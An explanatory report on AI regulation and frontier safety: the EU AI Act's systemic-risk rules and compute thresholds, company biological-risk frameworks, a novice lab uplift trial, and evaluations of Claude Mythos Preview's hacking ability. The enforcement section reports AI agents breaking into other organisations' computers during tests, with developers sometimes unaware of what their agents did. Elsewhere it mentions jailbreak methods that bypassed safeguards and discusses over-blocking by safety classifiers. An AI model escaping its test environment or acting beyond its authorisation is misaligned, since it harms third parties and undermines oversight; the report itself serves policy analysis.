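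Others argued about fairness between suppliers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, used internal documents in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) to show that large American technology companies had tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act. The companies wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that build products on their models. A small firm selling a recruitment tool would then have had to answer for a model whose training data it had never seen. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in a brief quoted in Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* that regulation had to apply throughout a product's life, "not just at the application layer".

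The Parliament made a similar case. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, who said the Parliament wanted rules for the entire value chain, from the model's developer to the final seller. Developers could then deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever people later used the model for. This argument concerns present harms and who is in the best position to prevent them.

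OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a week before the Council finalised its position, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says members of the Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but excitement over ChatGPT intensified the debate. A small group of members then rewrote the relevant parts of the bill in 11 days, The Express Tribune reported. Their draft made copyright central, which had little to do with the prospect of AGI.

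The Act was also negotiated amid fears of catastrophe. Gabriele Mazzini, its principal drafter at the Commission, later told the newspaper NZZ that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which is hostile to the Act, quotes him and points to the pause letter. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament.

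That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes their resistance to intense lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, though France and Germany also had young AI companies to protect. Negotiators reached a compromise in December after about 36 hours of talks, and the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

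The duties for all general-purpose models would very likely exist even if nobody had expected AGI. National governments had accepted some version of them before the extinction warnings, and the unfairness to smaller firms was enough to justify them. The stricter tier owes more to concern about advanced AI. The Act never mentions AGI, but its preamble includes models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks, and hardly anyone would have thought of those risks from using the chatbots of 2023. The same passage also lists harmful bias and discrimination.

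### What counts as systemic risk

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, though it doesn't have to match people at any of them. As a working rule, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

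Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

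The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, and a model could meet it in 2024 but not in 2027 without having changed. Definitions of AGI usually compare AI with people, and experts dispute the result of that comparison, but a regulator can compare one model with another without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

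*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act gives two ways for a model to enter the stricter tier. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The second is for the European Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

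The Commission weighs criteria in an annex to the Act when making such a decision, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. Autonomy and tools matter most for the models behind AI agents. A small model with access to a company's bank accounts might do more damage than a larger one that can only write text.

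Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities. The company can argue that the model's particular features prevent it from posing a systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission keeps a public list of the models it has classified as posing such a risk.

As a baseline, Article 53 requires the provider of a model to document it, give the businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

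Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attacks.

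### How to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula: 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those only the parameters in use count.)

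A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 3.6 times the threshold. With the same data, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the compute total, along with the main training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If it then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the cost of a training run at the threshold as tens of millions of euros.

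### What the threshold measures

Compute is a convenient first filter because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a regulator can apply one threshold without testing every model on the market. Models trained with more compute have also tended to do better across a wide range of tasks, though Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

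A model's training compute doesn't indicate how much harm it does. The figure is the same whether the model stays in a laboratory or advises millions of patients, and whether or not its safeguards work. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has therefore proposed a way to measure a model's reach. It treats bias as a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model, even if the model's abilities are far from the frontier. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold's compute could do a great deal of harm through bias if half of Europe's employers used it to rank job applicants.

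*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold may also become a worse measure of capability. Regulators chose it when most progress came from larger training runs. Developers have since improved results by having models reason for longer when answering questions, and that computation isn't part of training. The Act's rules also apply to a "model", not the whole system around it, although good tools and instructions can make the same model much more capable.

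The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations, and some of their models will be well behind the best. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission is reviewing it.

The Act's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. On paper, these provisions answer much of the criticism of the threshold. But while companies have to report models above it, the Commission has to find dangerous smaller models itself, which takes expert staff, and the AI Office has few of them.

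### The Code of Practice and its list of risks

Article 55 doesn't specify which systemic risks a company has to examine or how. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 after nearly a thousand participants had contributed to the drafting, gives those details. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show the Commission in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that applies to models with systemic risk.

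Every signatory to that chapter must assess four risks from such a model: that it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that people could lose control of it, that it could carry out or assist cyberattacks, and that it could manipulate people on a large scale. The company must decide beforehand how much of each risk is acceptable, much as several developers already did under their own safety policies.

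The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that signatories could choose to consider. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The final text requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have to assess discrimination in full only if they identify it as one of those risks.

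The strongest legal argument for leaving discrimination off the mandatory list is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. Simple hiring software discriminated against people long before large language models existed, so discrimination isn't specific to the most capable models. The Act also has separate rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, and discrimination law applies to employers whatever tools they use. Someone can accept this argument and still consider discrimination extremely serious.

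However, the definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and the preamble mentions discrimination as a risk of these models. Products built on the same model can share its biases, and an employer who buys one of them can't retrain the model. Testing the underlying model may be the only practical way to find such a fault. The European Parliament made this argument about the value chain in 2023.

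Later events strengthened the case for including discrimination. The separate rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. Until then, part of the protection that was supposed to make assessing discrimination unnecessary doesn't apply. Although the Code leaves discrimination off its mandatory list, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission still includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A company that ignored those threats could break the law even if it followed the Code's list.

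The drafting history shows that discrimination lost its place on the list, but not whether preoccupation with AGI or pressure from industry was responsible. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, and loss of control stayed on the list. Industry also pressed for a shorter and lighter text. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl based partly on interviews with insiders, describes how Meta's chief lobbyist attacked the second draft and threatened not to sign, while Google expressed doubts about taking part.

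The drafters would have had good reason to include weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation even if they had not expected much more capable AI, since people can misuse a model of ordinary ability for all three. Loss of control was the most speculative risk on the list in 2025, when most of the evidence for it came from laboratory tests, but it looked far less speculative a year later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

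The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

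The AI Office had more than 125 employees by July, but only 36 of them worked in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, a group of researchers and campaigners urged it to use them early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

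The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month, to more than 30 companies. Some concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data. In others, the Commission asked the developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

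By then the Commission had a specific reason to ask about security, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

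On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know themselves what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This is a serious difficulty because the Act relies on companies to report their own failures.

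An open letter to EU leaders that month, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), called on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about training compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. Without such checks, a developer that understated its compute could avoid those duties until someone noticed.

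Virkkunen has not based her case for enforcement on AGI. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that in October she suggested companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, and said the present risks lay mainly in cybersecurity. But she also warned of graver risks in the future, such as terrorists using highly capable models. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic would make sense even to someone who considered AGI impossible, because the break-ins had already happened.

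It is less clear whether the Act applies to these tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests. But Article 55 explicitly requires providers to assess risks that stem from development. The companies' position is weakest for models already on sale when they tested them, because the exemption covers only the period before release. For unreleased models, the two provisions are hard to reconcile.

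*AI 2027* warns that companies could automate AI research in secret, and a broad exemption would matter a great deal to that concern. On the lawyers' reading, the Act's strictest duties might not apply to a model that a company used internally for months before selling it.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined either company over the incidents.

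## Biological-weapons thresholds applied on incomplete evidence

The largest AI developers began publishing voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, two years before the EU's Code of Practice. A framework describes a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. The company then tests new models for signs that they are approaching the threshold and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it.

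Some of these safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, are meant to stop customers from misusing the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

### Thresholds for models that did not yet exist

Anthropic's framework came first, in September 2023. FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* says that ARC Evals, now METR, helped write it. Anthropic loosely copied the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.

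One weakness of the comparison with biosafety is that the highest biosafety levels are for organisms that exist, whereas Anthropic (2023) was writing rules for "systems that have never been built before". It defined levels only up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. The policy hardly affected the products Anthropic was selling, but the company's tests of Claude 2 had suggested a real risk that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3.

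In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was becoming more careful "as our systems get closer to AGI". It rated risks from low to critical in four areas and called its thresholds "speculative". Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The company planned to have the framework working by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to become real.

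| Framework | Biological threshold | If a model arrived before its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Pause training or delay release |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "High": enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a novel one | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" |
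| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, or an expert to develop novel ones | Put release or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing |

A model could cross any of these biological thresholds without being AGI, since it would only have to be good at biology. The expectation of AGI helps explain why companies wrote the frameworks so early, and it influenced other thresholds more. For example, OpenAI's "critical" level for autonomy included a model that could do AI research entirely by itself, which OpenAI thought might set off runaway self-improvement.

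Because a company can't test a model continuously during training, Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to design tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous.

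Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the warning test triggers at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again after a fourfold increase, at 396. The test then triggers, and effective compute would still have to grow by about half before the model became dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used a factor of six for both the interval between tests and the minimum margin, so with the same figures its second test could come at 594 units, with almost no margin left. Both plans depend on the company knowing how far below the dangerous level its tests trigger. Nobody knew this for biological weapons, because nobody had seen a model at the dangerous level.

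### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

By May 2025, Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That month, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

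The clearest warning sign was that Opus 4 did substantially better than its predecessor on two long virology tasks. On one of them it scored 0.83, while Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, scored 0.55. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

Other tests gave less reason for concern. Anthropic had set its alarm level at beating experts on 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Opus 4 beat them on only 17, one fewer than its predecessor. Opus 4 also beat the average expert on a virology test that combined text and images, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done the same, so the test could not distinguish the two models.

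Anthropic had decided before these tests were complete that its next top model would probably get the stronger safeguards. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to practice running them. Both reasons depend on expecting more capable models later. Anthropic also said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. It was the first product OpenAI had rated "High" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI conceded in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements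 could take a model over the threshold even if none looked important by itself.

The agent scored no higher than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It was better than they were at correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but still worse than the median PhD scientist. Its main advantage was finding obscure published information. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard biology questions requiring thorough literature searches. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Seven experts who tried the agent thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

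OpenAI also had contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology take two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one subject, the average score was 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On the other, it was 36.9 per cent with the agent and 37.8 per cent without it. The study could detect only a large effect, so it might well have missed a modest one. The contractors also used a version of the finished product, apparently with its safeguards on, so the agent may have refused to give information the underlying model could have provided. The quizzes therefore offer some reassurance about the product but not much about that model.

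In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence.

### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Anthropic's main new safeguard for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. They initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long sequences of expert help, because it didn't think would-be attackers were stopped by a lack of single, widely available facts. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions, though only in a narrow range of traffic, and to increase its computing costs moderately. Organisations it has vetted can get exemptions.

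OpenAI added two filters to ChatGPT agent. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether they are dangerous. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the slower filter caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous material, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block safe uses, and chose to accept this in order to catch more of the dangerous material. It was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted users in fields such as biodefence.

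A person who uses the agent to book a holiday loses very little, although OpenAI's filters scan all the agent's traffic and OpenAI's staff may review suspicious conversations. The burden falls mainly on people with legitimate questions about biology, especially students and small laboratories that can't easily get an exemption. The size of this burden is unclear because Anthropic's report gives no rate of false alarms and OpenAI's figures come from test cases much harder than ordinary conversations.

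### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The companies had mostly tested what their models knew. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know who was in which group.

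The models included Claude Opus 4, and their safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested the ability Anthropic had worried about in May.

Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a procedure. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person in groups this size could easily be due to chance.

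The AI group looked better on some other measures. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices could do a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 per cent could do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent. The interval therefore includes both a reduction in success and a large increase. They put the probability that AI improved success at all at about 85 per cent.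 Because so few people had finished the tasks, the researchers added this analysis after planning the trial, which is a reason to treat it as suggestive.

The low completion rates also weaken the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time. The results are good evidence against a very large effect, but they don't rule out one big enough to matter.

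They also don't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave novices significant help, and the trial, the largest of its kind, still couldn't rule out more than a doubling. Even an exact estimate might not have settled whether the help was too much, because "significantly assist" has no stated cutoff.

How far the result applies to later models depends on why the participants failed. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could make fewer such mistakes. Manual skill may be harder for a chatbot to teach, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some participants also underused the models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.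 Future users may be more skilled, and developers may connect models to automated laboratory equipment.

Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. In other respects the trial was easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could attempt some tasks separately, so even completing the core sequence did not show that they could carry out a whole project alone. Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests, yet in the trial they gave novices modest help at most. A higher score on those tests in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a proportionate increase in danger, but a trial with mid-2025 models can't show that the increase is small.

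### Known and novel weapons

By 2026, Anthropic was using separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). It considers CB-1 reached. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

It makes sense to separate known weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2), as Google DeepMind did in 2024. A novice who wants to copy a known weapon needs instructions and practical skill, and doctors may already have a vaccine or treatment. Designing a new weapon takes expertise, and there may be no defence against it. Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant to CB-1 but provides almost no evidence about CB-2, because it included no experts.

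CB-2 is also much harder to test for. When Anthropic checked in 2025 whether Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, its evidence included the opinion of one specialist who had questioned the model over two days. It also included a set of "creative biology" questions with no clear pass mark and no finished human baseline, which Anthropic itself treated as a weak signal. Anthropic may have had better tests by 2026, but it still had to judge how much a model would help someone make a weapon that doesn't exist, and no safe experiment could settle that question.

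### Companies as their own examiners

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence. The argument for doing so is strong, because a rating that was too high would have denied some biologists useful answers until OpenAI corrected it, whereas one that was too low could have led to deaths. This is a fairly easy case of the evidence dilemma, since the safeguards were narrow and reversible.

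Critics object that the same company sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders oversees this process. The blogger thezvi welcomed the first version in 2023 but warned, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that it relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics. *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 forum post, argued that OpenAI's security standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. The thresholds themselves may also be too lenient. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* judged that Anthropic's original ones probably allowed too much risk.

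The frameworks also depend on assumptions about attackers. OpenAI assumes that someone building a biological weapon would need a model's help over weeks or months, which would give its monitors time to notice. Anthropic assumes that getting round its filters is of little use to an attacker if doing so also makes the model much less capable. Both companies consulted biosecurity experts and both assumptions are plausible, but neither company can test them on real attackers. Experts can also misjudge how well novices will perform. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

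Self-assessment is less of a problem for the 2025 decisions, because both companies chose the more expensive rating. A reputation for building dangerously powerful models may have some marketing value, but extra security and blocked customers make it expensive to get. Self-assessment is a much bigger problem when a company concludes that a model is safe enough, as Anthropic did for CB-2. If that conclusion is wrong, the mistake saves the company money, and outsiders may not discover it until someone has misused the model.

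Independent testers can find some of these mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven general methods of bypassing OpenAI's safeguards that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them before release. OpenAI still decided what the institute could examine and whether the fixes were sufficient.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

A threshold seriously constrains a company only if the company will stop when it reaches the threshold without adequate safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

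Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

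Anthropic originally took a stricter view of competition. Under its 2023 policy, dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous. The policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI had already moved away from that position in 2025. It said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce the change and ensure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

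The argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the public may be no safer. But every company in a close race can say this about the others. Anthropic's old promise would have set the company back most in such a race, and the promise no longer applies there. External reviewers can find that safeguards are inadequate, but publishing that finding doesn't oblige anyone to stop training.

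The biological safeguards of 2025 would be reasonable even if nobody expected AGI, because they address what someone might do with a model already being sold. The promise to pause depended much more on expecting far more powerful systems, since it committed Anthropic to giving up revenue and its competitive position because of dangers that might appear only in the next model. That expectation also made the promise hard to keep, because a company that thinks AGI is close has the most to lose if a rival builds it first.

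## Claude Mythos Preview and government action on AI hacking ability

Hacking ability is easier to measure than the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because a tester can give a model some software and see whether it breaks in. In the spring of 2026, such tests of one model alarmed banks and governments, although its developer did not present it as AGI. This is the clearest case so far for judging whether one strong ability can have large effects before AI is generally intelligent.

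### Why Anthropic held the model back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let intruders in. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The developers had fixed both by the time Anthropic described them.

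Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

The announcement never mentions AGI. The only forecast it depends on is that other developers would soon build models with the same skill, which someone who considers AGI impossible could easily accept. If others had been unlikely to catch up, Anthropic would still have had a reason to keep the model from criminals, but much less reason to hurry.

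Anthropic, however, describes Mythos as a general-purpose model and attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. The case can therefore show that one ability may matter a great deal before others catch up, but not that a collection of specialised systems like those Drexler described would have had the same effect.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in two ways. In the simpler exercises, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

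The harder exercises take place on a "range", a simulated network where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

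| Model | The Last Ones: attempts that finished | The Last Ones: average steps completed | Cooling Tower: attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | Not stated |

With only ten attempts each, a rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The results on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the later version had improved, because no model had finished that range before.

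Both ranges are easier than many real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

The absence of defenders matters a good deal when interpreting a 30 per cent success rate. If an attacker could make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. On a defended network, the first failure might alert staff who then lock the intruder out, making the other four attempts much less likely to succeed.

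### Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. AISI found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend.

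The institute could not measure how far the two models exceeded the trend, because Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and none would take an expert more than 12 hours. The institute also has few human timings for those tasks. It says the two models may be an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster trend.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, thought that people were overreacting to a different graph, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that models can complete. He objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph required only a 50 per cent success rate and covered only software. He wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many kinds of test. He guessed that Mythos would score below 20 per cent, and perhaps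 below 10, on a benchmark of paid online work.

Marcus and AISI can both be right, because a model can be about as good as expected overall and much better than expected at hacking. Marcus's objection to the 50 per cent standard doesn't apply to AISI's trend, which uses an 80 per cent standard. He makes a good case that Mythos was not an important step towards general intelligence, but a bank's security staff would still have had to prepare for the model's hacking ability.

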